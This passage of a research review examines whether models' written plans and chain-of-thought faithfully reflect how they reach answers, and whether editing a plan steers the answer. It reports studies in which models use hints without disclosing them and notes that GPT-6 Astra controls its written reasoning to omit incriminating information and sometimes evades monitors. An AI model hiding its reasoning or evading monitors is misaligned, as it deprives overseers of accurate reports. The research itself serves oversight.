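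A pseudocode plan can be a skeleton of this kind, and Wen and colleagues told their annotator to leave out low-level details. Abstract steps may therefore limit the problem. But the annotator sometimes included such details anyway, as in the prime-number plan that starts at 53.

### Evidence from written reasoning in general

Researchers have studied unaltered chain-of-thought much more than unaltered plans. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the order hinted at an answer. Models often changed their answers and then wrote logical-sounding explanations that left out the real cause, according to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026). The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). Models sometimes still reached the right answer, which suggests they hadn't needed all of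 the text.

Those models are now old, but newer ones trained specifically to reason have a similar problem. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at the AI company Anthropic put hints in prompts and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned using them. It often did so less than 20% of the time. Jia and Mu (2026) cite this result as a motivation for *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, in which they altered individual reasoning steps and found that written reasoning matters more on tasks that are harder for the model.

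Boppana and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without changing the text. They predicted the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from the models' internal activity. Stopping the models as soon as the predicted answer looked certain cut the text by up to 80% on a general-knowledge exam and 30% on graduate-level science questions, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on the easier exam was unnecessary for the answer. But the models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the internal prediction also shifted a lot, so these moments were not just for show.

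Even when some steps matter, readers may not be able to tell which. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and measured the proportion of continuations that reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that proportion by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar sentences suggesting that it might have made an error. The one about the problem setup made no difference, but the one about the position of point A raised the proportion from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a sign error.

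The researchers then trained other models as judges to find the consequential steps from the text alone, and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each judge ranked highest. When the original answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of the stronger judges' choices were consequential, close to the best score the noisy data allowed. When the answer was right, the figure was only 8% to 16%, though the best possible score was 72%. The judges may have done better on wrong answers partly because the consequential step was often the line that stated the answer, which is easy to find.

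This measure can miss steps that the model needs, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always works out that courier C is best, every continuation ends in C and no step changes the proportion that do. The model might still depend on having written down which couriers have insurance. Their results therefore show that the text is a poor guide to where an answer became more likely, but they don't show that most of the text is useless.

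### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers can test whether a model uses a step by changing what the model computed at that step while leaving the text unchanged. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* and compared the results with those of ordinary text edits.

They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, questions about made-up facts. For example, a prompt might include these:

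- The guardian of Mib is Tolp.
- The rival of Tolp is Sarn.
- The rival of Drev is Kesh.

If the question asks for the rival of Mib's guardian, the model should write "Step 1: Tolp" and end with "Sarn". The researchers wrote a second version in which Mib's guardian is Drev, so the model writes "Step 1: Drev" and ends with "Kesh". They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, while it wrote "Drev". Then they reran the original question and substituted those activations at the point where the model had written "Tolp", leaving "Tolp" in the visible text. If the model used that step, its answer should change to "Kesh".

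A change to any other answer didn't count, which makes this a strict test. The questions had two to six steps, and the researchers used only runs where the model had originally answered correctly in the right format. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| What the researchers changed | Answer changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| The text of the step | 88.2% |
| Activations at the step | 76.9% |
| Activations at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
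| Activations at a random position | 11.3% |

The model therefore used most of the steps it wrote. On the same items, the success rate was 11.4 points higher for the text edits than for the activation changes. The gap was 20.2 points for two-step questions and 6.6 points for six-step questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model depends on its reasoning, especially on easy questions.

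Part of the gap may come from the activation method. Even when the researchers used it to change the original fact, which the model needed, the answer changed only 83% of the time, less often than with text edits. They changed the activations at only one layer at a time, so the model could still pick up traces of "Tolp" from earlier layers, whereas the text edits replaced the word completely.

The smaller model depended less on its written steps. Its rate with activation changes was 54.8% overall and fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Both models are far smaller than current flagship models, and looking up made-up facts is much simpler than most reasoning.

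The study did not include pseudocode plans, but its method would suit a plan that contains specific values, such as the date in the New Zealand example. It would be harder to apply to a line like `if is_relevant(source)`, which has no result to swap.

### When the reasoning comes before the plan

CodePlan's models write their plan first, with no earlier reasoning, but current models often work differently. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. If a user asks such a model for a pseudocode plan followed by an answer, the model may solve the problem before it writes the first line of the plan. The plan may then summarize finished work, and it may leave out whatever decided the answer.

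Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much gets lost between a model's thinking and its visible answer. Young gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer, and examined 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The hints came up in these places:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
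|---|---|
| Thinking and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its visible answer ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In their visible answers, models fairly often disclosed that they had followed a professor, but less often disclosed that they had used unauthorised information.

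Young detected mentions by searching for keywords such as "professor", "source" and "pattern". A long piece of thinking could easily contain one of these words by chance, so the true gap may be smaller. The visible answers were not plans, but a plan that a model writes after thinking is also part of its visible output and could omit the same things.

Even full access to the model's thinking would not settle how it reached its answer, because the answer may not follow from the thinking. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats whether it does as a separate question. A plan written at the end is a reliable account only if it matches the thinking and the thinking matches the process that produced the answer.

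### Why a summary can still be worth reading

A plan doesn't have to be the cause of an answer to reveal a problem with it. Suppose the courier plan contained this line:

`suitable = [c for c in suitable if pays_commission(c)]`

The user never asked for a courier that pays commission, so anyone who saw this line would have good reason to distrust the recommendation, even if the model had chosen a courier before writing the plan. Similarly, a reader who spots the faulty formula for the last Friday in February knows to check the date, whatever the model did internally.

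Some evidence suggests that reading more of what a model writes helps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In Young's data, a keyword for the hint appeared in the thinking in 88% of cases, but in the visible answer in only 33%. These results support reading the original reasoning where possible more than they support relying on a plan written afterwards.

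A plan with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model can leave things out. Such omissions may be getting easier for models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade monitors, mostly in tests where it was told to. A pseudocode plan is usually much shorter than that reasoning, so a model could omit the line about commission and the plan would still look complete.

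## Do models follow pseudocode that someone else wrote?

Someone who wants to steer a model can write the pseudocode themselves, or get it from another model, and supply it with the question instead of waiting to correct a plan the model writes. Because the model didn't write the supplied plan, the plan can't be something it wrote to justify an answer it already had.

### Instructions written as pseudocode

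Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, ran an early test of this. They took 132 language tasks, such as classifying sentiment, answering questions about a passage and paraphrasing, and rewrote the instructions for each one by hand as a Python-style function. Slightly shortened, the pseudocode for sentiment looks like this:

```
def generate_sentiment(sentence: str) -> str:
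    """Predict the sentiment of the sentence.
    Return "positive" or "negative"."""
    # predict the sentiment
    if sentiment_is_positive(sentence):
        return "positive"
    return "negative"
```

The text in triple quotes is a docstring, which describes the function in ordinary language. The prompt ends by calling the function on a particular sentence, as if typed into a Python interpreter, and the model has to supply the result. The researchers added no steps to those in the original prose instructions.

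They tested two sizes of BLOOM, which was trained on prose and code together, and two sizes of CodeGen, which had extra training on Python. They scored classification with weighted F1, which combines how often the model's labels are right with how many of the true labels it finds. For all tasks together they used ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the output's words and their order match a reference answer. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

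| Model | Classification, prose | Classification, pseudocode | All tasks, prose | All tasks, pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B | 0.239 | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.330 |
| CodeGen 6B | 0.215 | 0.375 | 0.257 | 0.354 |
| BLOOM 3B | 0.214 | 0.288 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| BLOOM 7B | 0.203 | 0.285 | 0.247 | 0.297 |

Pseudocode raised the classification score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, and the overall score by a relative 12% to 38%. But the models did poorly on these tasks with or without it. Always giving the most common label would have scored 36.2 on classification, and only CodeGen 6B with pseudocode beat that.

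On question-answering tasks, both BLOOM models did slightly worse with pseudocode than with prose. Mishra and colleagues point out that the pseudocode for these tasks often contained no more detail than the prose. For one dataset, the function body was a single line that returned `get_answer_from_passage(passage, question)`. Pseudocode did help with multiple-choice questions, where the instructions also have to specify whether to return the option's label or its text.

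Zhang, Dugan and colleagues (2023) found less consistent gains in *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts*, which compared code-like prompts with ordinary text on three GPT models, using tasks such as question-answering, sentiment analysis and summarisation. With few exceptions, code prompts did not consistently do better, and for some tasks the style of the code had a large effect on performance.

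The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, focused on questions where the answer depends on whether certain conditions hold. They turned the text into code without adding information. Across three models, the code version scored higher in 11 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 8.5 points, and the text version scored higher in the other four, by an average of 4.2. Code did better for all three models on the two datasets that required the most reasoning.

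### What the models used

The docstring is often a paraphrase of the original instructions, so Mishra and colleagues' pseudocode prompts contain a prose version of the task as well as a code version. To separate the two, they removed the docstrings and comments from the pseudocode, and also tried adding them to the prose. The scores for all tasks were:

| Instructions | CodeGen 6B | BLOOM 7B |
|---|---|---|
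| Full pseudocode | 0.354 | 0.297 |
| Pseudocode without docstrings or comments | 0.335 | 0.269 |
| Prose with docstrings and comments added | 0.275 | 0.266 |
| Prose | 0.257 | 0.247 |

CodeGen kept most of its gain with the code alone, so the gain did not come only from the docstring. BLOOM did about equally well with the code alone and with the expanded prose, which suggests that much of its gain came from the extra explanation.

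Another experiment replaced the instructions with two worked examples. CodeGen 6B scored 0.275 when the examples were calls to a function with a descriptive name, and 0.239 when the function was named `func`. This difference is what one would expect if models infer what an undefined function does from its name.

When the two examples were in plain text, however, the score was only 0.088, far below the score for even a function call with an uninformative name. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so they may have just continued the plain text, whereas a function call makes it clear that a result should come next. If so, pseudocode helped partly by getting the model to answer at all, and current models don't need that help. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and colleagues found that code prompts did relatively better after a model had been fine-tuned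 on text instructions.

### One plan for a whole task

*Language Models as Compilers* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents Think-and-Execute, a method in which one model writes pseudocode and a second model follows it. The first model is given three example questions from a task, without answers, and analyses what they have in common. It then writes one piece of pseudocode for the whole task. For each question, the second model simulates running that pseudocode and writes down what the code would print. The same model can do both jobs.

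One task gives a chain of claims about who is lying. In one example, Vina is truthful, Helene calls Vina a liar, Kandi vouches for Helene, Jamey calls Kandi a liar, and Ka calls Jamey one. The question is whether Ka tells the truth. Simplified, the pseudocode is:

```
truthful = read_starting_fact(text)
for speaker, claim, target in read_claims(text):
    if claim == "lies":
        truthful[speaker] = not truthful[target]
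    else:
        truthful[speaker] = truthful[target]
    print(speaker, truthful[speaker])
```

The model works through the loop in words: Helene is lying, so Kandi is too, Jamey tells the truth, and Ka is lying. The `print` line is an instruction to write down each result before going on. Removing such lines made answers worse, as did removing the comments and replacing the variable names with meaningless letters.

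Chae and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with 250 questions each. GPT-3.5 wrote both the pseudocode and, for comparison, a prose plan for each task. The researchers also wrote pseudocode by hand. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model answering | Chain-of-thought | GPT-3.5's prose plan | Human pseudocode | GPT-3.5's pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 18.4 | 19.9 | 22.2 | 30.8 |
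| CodeLlama-13B | 28.2 | 20.3 | 30.4 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.0 | 37.8 | 55.7 | 60.4 |

Pseudocode written by GPT-3.5 helped both GPT-3.5 itself and the two smaller CodeLlama models, and beat the prose plans by 11 to 23 points. By contrast, Tong and colleagues found that models did no better when they wrote and simulated their own code than when they reasoned in prose. The prose plans here may have been unusually weak, since two of the three models did better with an ordinary chain-of-thought than with these plans. Chae and colleagues based the prose plans on human examples with about as much information as the pseudocode, but a `print` line is also an instruction to show working at a particular point. A prose plan could include the same kind of instruction, such as "after each claim, write down whether the speaker is truthful".

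The comparison with human pseudocode is less clear than it looks from the averages. With GPT-3.5, the human version did better on four of the seven tasks, including one about a person's daily schedule (84% against 68%). Its average was lower mainly because of two tasks about keeping track of objects. Each average depends on only seven pieces of pseudocode, so a single poor one can lower it by several points.

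A shared plan has an advantage for steering, because a person could check it once and use it for every question of that type. But any mistake they missed would affect all of those questions.

### Why another model's plan is better evidence

A model that understands a question may write both a good plan and a correct answer, so the two can tend to occur together even if the plan has no effect on the answer. If a researcher keeps the question and the answering model the same but swaps in a plan from elsewhere, any difference in accuracy beyond chance must come from the plan.

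Chae and colleagues did this by pairing three models in every combination. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model that wrote the pseudocode | CodeLlama-13B answering | CodeLlama-34B answering | GPT-3.5 answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 30.9 | 32.5 | 33.9 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 33.0 | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 60.4 |

The last column is the best evidence in the paper that supplied pseudocode affects answers. GPT-3.5 scored 33.9% with CodeLlama-13B's pseudocode, hardly better than CodeLlama-13B did with the same pseudocode. GPT-3.5 scored 36.9% answering directly and 48.0% with a chain-of-thought. If it had ignored the pseudocode, a bad version should not have lowered its score that much.

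GPT-3.5's own pseudocode could do even more damage. When it skipped the analysis and wrote the pseudocode straight away, its accuracy fell to 21.8%.

Chae and colleagues do not report checking whether the wrong answers were the ones that the faulty pseudocode implied, so their results show that the pseudocode influenced the answers but not that it controlled them.

### Training models to restate instructions

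Writing pseudocode is tedious, and many people can't do it. In *Training with Pseudo-Code for Instruction Following*, Kumar, Murthy and colleagues (2025) therefore train a model to translate a prose request into pseudocode before it responds. This pseudocode is meant only to restate the request, unlike CodePlan's plans, which work out how to carry it out. Another model, Mixtral, wrote most of the training examples. For some of the data, the researchers tested whether Mixtral could complete the task from the pseudocode alone. If it could complete the task only from the original prose, they had it repair the pseudocode.

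They trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, once with the pseudocode and once without. The revised results from March 2026 include these, in per cent, with the prose-trained model first in each pair:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Granite 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format and wording rules) | 39 → 46 | 44 → 48 | 44 → 48 |
| FollowBench (several constraints at once) | 40 → 47 | 40 → 47 | 54 → 49 |
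| GSM8K (school maths) | 33 → 61 | 52 → 72 | 2 → 66 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 71 → 71 | 81 → 52 | 14 → 68 |

Every model's average score on five instruction-following benchmarks rose by about three to seven points, or 8% to 21% in relative terms. The gains in mathematics are much larger, but some of the reported gains are hard to believe. HellaSwag questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the prose-trained Granite 3.1 scored 14%, probably because it gave many answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

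Some scores also fell. Both Granite models did worse on FollowBench, and Kumar and colleagues could not find out why. Qwen lost 29 points on HellaSwag. The models generally got better at following every kind of formatting instruction except keeping to a requested length. Results on programming tasks were mixed. Qwen's average rose, but its score for repairing JavaScript from failing tests fell from 48% to 13%.

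In one published example, the user asked for a summary of an article in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted section titles. The model restated the request as pseudocode that included the 300 words and the highlighting but left out the ban on commas. Its response was full of commas, highlighted nothing and ran to only about 275 words, so it also broke the two rules that were in the pseudocode. In another example, the pseudocode for a film review included `case="lower"`, and the model wrote the review in lower case. But the original request, which was still in the context, also asked for lower case, so the model may have been following that instead.

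The responses in the training data don't always match the pseudocode closely either. In one example, the user asks for a short story, but the pseudocode calls a function named `generate_code` and returns `code`. The response is a story.

Kumar and colleagues also replaced the model's pseudocode with pseudocode written by people. They put it at the start of the model's output, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. A person steering a model by rewriting its plan would do something similar. All six models scored higher on average with the human pseudocode, by 3 to 12 points, the reverse of Chae and colleagues' result. But the comparison used only 20 questions per task, and some science scores, such as 94% and 7%, are impossible with 20 questions. The two sets of scores may therefore not cover the same questions.

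### Plans for a diffusion model

St Sauver's experiment also passed plans between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 planning for the diffusion model LLaDA. The plans were all in prose, but they came in four formats. A strategy plan gave the general approach in a sentence or two, and an outline listed the steps. A constraints plan listed key facts and likely mistakes, while a hybrid plan combined a strategy with key facts. LLaDA's accuracy, in per cent, was:

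| Benchmark | No plan | Strategy | Outline | Constraints | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 35.8 | 37.4 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| HumanEval (writing Python) | 37.2 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 48.2 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 19.1 | 28.5 | 21.5 | 14.5 | 31.2 |

On school maths, all four formats helped about equally. On programming and number puzzles, a list of facts without a method led to worse results than no plan. So a plan's content can matter a great deal even when the notation stays the same.

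The planner's ability also mattered. On GSM8K, plans from the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B cut LLaDA's accuracy to 68.8%. LLaDA was evidently using the plans' content, because plans written for a different problem cut its accuracy to 71.0%, while random tokens of the same length raised it slightly, to 78.2%.

Ordinary models, which write from left to right, may rely less on a supplied plan than LLaDA does. With the same Sonnet plans, Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.7 points on GSM8K, while LLaDA gained 11.6. On HumanEval, Llama gained 1.3 points and LLaDA gained 12.8. The two models gained equally on Countdown.

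St Sauver examined 169 of LLaDA's wrong answers on GSM8K by hand and found none where it had ignored the plan. In 100, the plan was right but LLaDA made a mistake in the working, and in 27, the plan led it to the wrong answer. However, a sample of wrong answers leaves out any case where the model ignored a bad plan and solved the problem correctly another way.

### Plans the model would not have chosen

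Almost all of the plans supplied in these studies were meant to produce the correct answer, which the model was also trying to give. Bad plans are a better test of whether a model follows the plan, but most of them were bad by accident, and the researchers counted only how many answers were wrong.

A simple test would be to swap the two return values in Mishra and colleagues' sentiment function, so that it returns "negative" for a positive sentence, and to change the docstring to match. A model that followed the pseudocode would then call a glowing film review "negative", while one that relied on its usual understanding of the task would call it "positive". None of these studies reports a test of this kind, in which the model is clearly told to do something it would not have chosen, with a known answer if it follows the instruction.

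## Does the answer change when a person edits the plan?

When a person edits a step in a model's reasoning, the answer may not change to match. The most direct evidence comes from Somov and colleagues, who edited checklists, queries and code traces in tasks where each edit implied exactly one new answer. They did not edit pseudocode plans, though two of the four structures they edited are close to code.

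### Edits with one correct result

In all four tasks, a fixed rule turns the structure that the model writes into an answer:

| Task | What the model writes first | What the researchers edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | A rubric with each item marked true or false | A mark | The number of items marked true |
| Checking a claim | Yes-or-no answers to questions about the evidence | An answer | Supported or refuted |
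| Checking a statement against a table | A query in a small formal language | A column or comparison | True or false |
| Predicting what a program returns | A trace, listing the variables' values at each line | A value | The returned value |

In one grading example, a student explains why removing each further electron from silicon takes more energy. The model marks seven of the eight rubric items true and gives a grade of 7. The researchers then change the mark for one of those seven items, on how potential energy relates to ionisation energy, to false. They keep the question and the student's answer the same, put the edited rubric at the start of the model's output as if the model had written it, and let the model fill in the grade. The model writes 6, which is the correct grade for the edited rubric.

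Let C(M) be the answer that a structure M implies. The model first writes M and answers Y. It then receives the edited structure M′ and answers Y′. The main measures are:

- **Agreement before the edit:** the share of cases where Y = C(M).
- **Agreement both times:** the share of cases where Y = C(M) and Y′ = C(M′).

The silicon example counts towards both measures. If the model had kept its grade of 7 after the edit, the example would count only towards agreement before the edit. The gap between the two is therefore the share of cases where the model's answer agreed with its own structure but not with the edited one.

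### How often the answer followed the edit

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. The averages were:

| Task | Agreement before the edit | Agreement both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | 63% | 46% | 18 points |
| Claims | 70% | 46% | 24 points |
| Table queries | 29% | 22% | 7 points |
| Code traces | 46% | 23% | 24 points |

(These gaps come from unrounded averages. The paper gives a range of 18 to 23 points for the three larger gaps, which fits its detailed results only if the largest model is left out.)

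Edits have some effect. When a model's grade matched its own rubric, it also matched the edited rubric about 72% of the time. For code traces, the figure was about 49%.

The small gap for table queries is misleading, because the models' answers seldom matched the results of their own queries even before the edits. Each answer is either true or false, so guesses would match a working query about half the time. The 29% match rate suggests that many of the models' queries didn't work. For the edited queries alone, the match rate was 48%, about what guessing would give, although the largest model reached 77%.

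Code traces are the closest of the four tasks to pseudocode in subject matter. Suppose the program is:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

For `f(3)`, the trace records that x is 3 and y is 4, and the program returns 8. If someone changes y to 7 in the trace, the answer should become 14. But the function and the input are still in the model's context, so the model can compute 8 again without using the trace.

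Some of the strongest models seem to do this. Agreement before the edit and agreement both times were:

| Model | Rubrics: before → both | Code traces: before → both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 44% → 17% | 26% → 13% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 63% → 52% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 85% → 75% | 66% → 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% → 70% | 74% → 16% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70% → 64% | 60% → 43% |

Larger Qwen models usually agreed with their own traces more often, but the largest followed edited traces the least. The larger models generally had smaller gaps on rubrics than the smallest model.

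### When the model can answer without the structure

The likely explanation is that a model good at working through code doesn't need the trace. A rubric grade is harder to get without filling in the rubric, because the grade is the number of items marked true. Models that graded without it were right only 27% of the time.

The models also judged more claims correctly when they wrote no intermediate answers (82%) than when they did (about 60%). They could evidently reach a verdict directly from the claim and the evidence, so a person's edit to an intermediate answer might not change the verdict.

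*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that models relied heavily on their free-text reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most tasks, larger models relied on it less. By contrast, the more capable of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's two models relied more on its written steps, but their questions used made-up facts that no model could have memorised. A more capable model can be better at using written steps and also better at answering without them.

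Ignoring an edited trace isn't always a fault. The program above does return 8, so the edit introduces a false statement, and the model had no warning in the standard prompt that someone might do this. A person who edits a plan often wants to change an instruction instead. For example, defining `is_relevant` as "reports a trial in people" doesn't contradict a request to summarise the research, and a model might follow that edit much more readily. Somov and colleagues' edits either introduce a mistake or correct one, so they don't show what happens when an edit specifies something the question left open.

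### Corrections and planted errors

The researchers planted an error in the model's structure if it was right and replaced it with the correct one if it was wrong. In one correction, the model had marked four rubric items true but given a grade of 6, which didn't match its rubric, though the paper mistakenly describes them as matching. When the researchers substituted the correct rubric, which had two true items, the model changed its grade to 2.

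Most models followed planted errors more often than corrections. The difference was clearest for rubrics and table queries, also appeared for code traces, and was smallest for claims. This is discouraging for steering, since people usually edit a plan to correct it.

However, the two kinds of edit involved different cases. The researchers made corrections only where the model had gone wrong, and those cases were probably harder. A model that misread a student's answer may still misread it after someone corrects the rubric, which could pull the grade back towards the wrong number. Giving the model both a correct and an incorrect structure for the same case would make the comparison fairer.

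### Three ways to make edits more effective

Somov and colleagues first tried stronger instructions. In one version of the prompt, they warned the model that someone might have altered the structure and told it to prioritize the structure over the original context. In the strongest version, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

They also tried preference training with DPO, which Cao and colleagues used for their agents. Each training pair had a better response that followed an edited structure and a worse, "stubborn" response that kept the original answer.

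For Qwen-3 8B, agreement both times was:

| Task | Standard prompt | Strongest instructions | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | 52% | 63% | 73% |
| Claims | 31% | 21% | 29% |
| Table queries | 19% | 19% | 26% |
| Code traces | 30% | 30% | 37% |

The strongest instructions had mixed effects. They lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score on rubrics from 27% to 17%, but raised Qwen-3 32B's score on claims from 50% to 76% and Llama-3.1 70B's from 59% to 75%. On code traces, Qwen3-235B stayed around 15% even with a prompt to trust the trace above everything else.

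Some failures may be due more to format than to the model ignoring the edit. With the strongest instructions, Qwen3-235B scored zero on judging the claims, although there were only two possible verdicts, so it probably wrote its verdicts in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

Preference training helped more consistently, but it didn't solve the problem. After training, Qwen-3 8B agreed with its own answers about the evidence on 93% of claims before they were edited, but on only 29% both before and after the edit. A person who saw only the unedited cases would think this model followed its reasoning almost perfectly. Llama-3.1 8B's score on code traces rose from 22% to 34%, but its results varied widely between training runs.

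The third remedy uses ordinary software for the final step. After filling in the rubric, the model writes a call such as `calculate_score([True, True, False])`, and the software counts the true items. This reduced the gap to below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. Two of the smallest models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on rubrics, apparently because they struggled to write a correct call.

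This result is less impressive than it sounds because the measure also changed. It now checks whether the model copied the edited structure into the call, after which the software is certain to return the matching answer. Copying a list is much easier than following it when the model would otherwise give a different answer.

Somov and colleagues conclude that the original gap arose largely because the models struggled to work out what a structure implied. But when discussing code traces, they argue that capable models actively bypassed the trace. Using the tool doesn't show which explanation is right, because it removes both the calculation and the opportunity to answer another way. Difficulty seems a poor explanation for Qwen3-235B's results, since the model agreed with its own traces 74% of the time. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's original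 gap on claims as 63 points when discussing the tool but 41 in the main results.

Using the tool also made the answers less accurate. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on table queries, from 40% to 30% on code traces and from 59% to 50% on claims, but hardly changed on grading. A model that writes a faulty query can sometimes still answer correctly by looking at the table, but the tool runs the faulty query as written. Developers who make the answer depend on a structure therefore need that structure to be good.

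### Edits to free-text reasoning

Somov and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen-3 models. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and others tested six open models that do reason before answering. They changed the conclusion of a model's reasoning by adding either a bare statement that another option was correct or a plausible argument for it. They then checked whether the final answer matched the new conclusion.

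The results below are averages over both kinds of edit, for 198 graduate-level science questions and 88 simpler factual ones:

| Model | Science questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 41% | 82% |
| OR1 | 30% | 50% |
| QwQ | 20% | 13% |

OR1 is R1-32B after further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This training made it less likely to follow an edited conclusion. QwQ was also trained this way, and on the factual questions it chose the edited answer less often than random guessing among the four options would. Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train reasoning models, so this result may be more relevant to current systems than the age of these models suggests.

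The models usually followed the edit more often when they had to answer immediately than when they could write an explanation first. In one case, QwQ's edited reasoning about a survey in Tunisia ended with option B, 39%. QwQ chose B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain first, it wrote that 39% was inconsistent with the data and chose A. The same could happen with a pseudocode plan, because the response after it is long enough for the model to change its answer.

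These edits were also abrupt. The rest of the reasoning still supported the original answer, so a model had good reason to reject a new conclusion at the end. When the researchers inserted a misleading step earlier, its effect depended on its wording. In one test, where they swapped the labels of the answer options, R1-32B handled the change consistently in 46% of science questions when the step read like ordinary reasoning, and in 63% when it read like the model checking or revising its work.

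"Consistently" here includes cases where the model openly rejected the misleading step and kept its original conclusion. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that plants flawed reasoning, similarly can count a response as faithful if the model points out the flaw and corrects it, but it counts "silent correction" as unfaithful. Neither response follows the edit, but an open objection at least lets someone trying to steer the model see that the edit didn't work.

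People would sometimes want the model to object to an edit. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o. In one case, the agent had to start from a denial that humans cause global warming but still reached almost the same final answer as before. Answers stayed nearly the same in 96% of science cases and 92% of general-knowledge cases, but only 20% of mathematical ones. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but reports auditing only 30 pieces of reasoning, so these percentages are rough at best.

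### Training a model to depend on its reasoning

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, trained models to rely more on written steps without needing people to label any data. They replace one step with an irrelevant fact on a related subject, let the model continue from there, and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. For a question q, reasoning r, edited reasoning r′ and original answer a, the score is

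log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

A score of 0 means the edit made no difference, and a score of 1 means it made the original answer about 2.7 times less likely. The researchers keep examples with scores between 0.5 and 8, since higher scores usually come from incoherent text. They then train the model on what it wrote after the replaced step, often with the correct answer added at the end.

On school maths, Qwen3-8B's average score was 1.33, compared with 0.58 for a version trained only to give correct answers. Its accuracy was 87%, against 90% for that version. When the researchers left out the training on correct answers, the score rose to 3.14 but accuracy fell to 39%.

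This method makes answers more sensitive to changes in the reasoning, but not necessarily more likely to follow it. One question asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. The question includes the facts that the music is upbeat and that funerals are sombre. Before training, replacing any reasoning step with an irrelevant fact had no effect on the answer. After training, each replacement made the original, correct answer about 20 times less likely. But the question still contained everything the model needed, so an irrelevant fact was no reason for the answer to change.

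Swaroop and colleagues' score rewards a model for becoming less sure of its original answer, whether or not the edit calls for a different one. Somov and colleagues' preference training rewards the specific answer that the edit implies, which is closer to what steering requires.

### Tools that let people edit reasoning

In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system for editing a model's reasoning directly, like a document. Early experiments suggested that changing the faulty step often wasn't enough, because the model could repeat its old mistakes afterwards. The system therefore marks the edit in bold, hides numbers elsewhere in the reasoning and removes most of the text after the edit. A second model rewrites the result, and the original model tries the question again.

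They measured how often the model got the corrected step right, and compared this with explaining the mistake in a chat:

| Model | Explaining in chat | Editing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 79% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 | 71% | 83% |

Editing worked better for all three, though between a tenth and a fifth of corrections still failed. A language model with access to worked solutions, rather than a person, made most of the edits. All the edits pointed towards the correct answer, which a model might sometimes have found by trying again. The researchers warn that a model may follow a user's mistaken edit just as readily and then justify the result, but they don't measure how often this happens.

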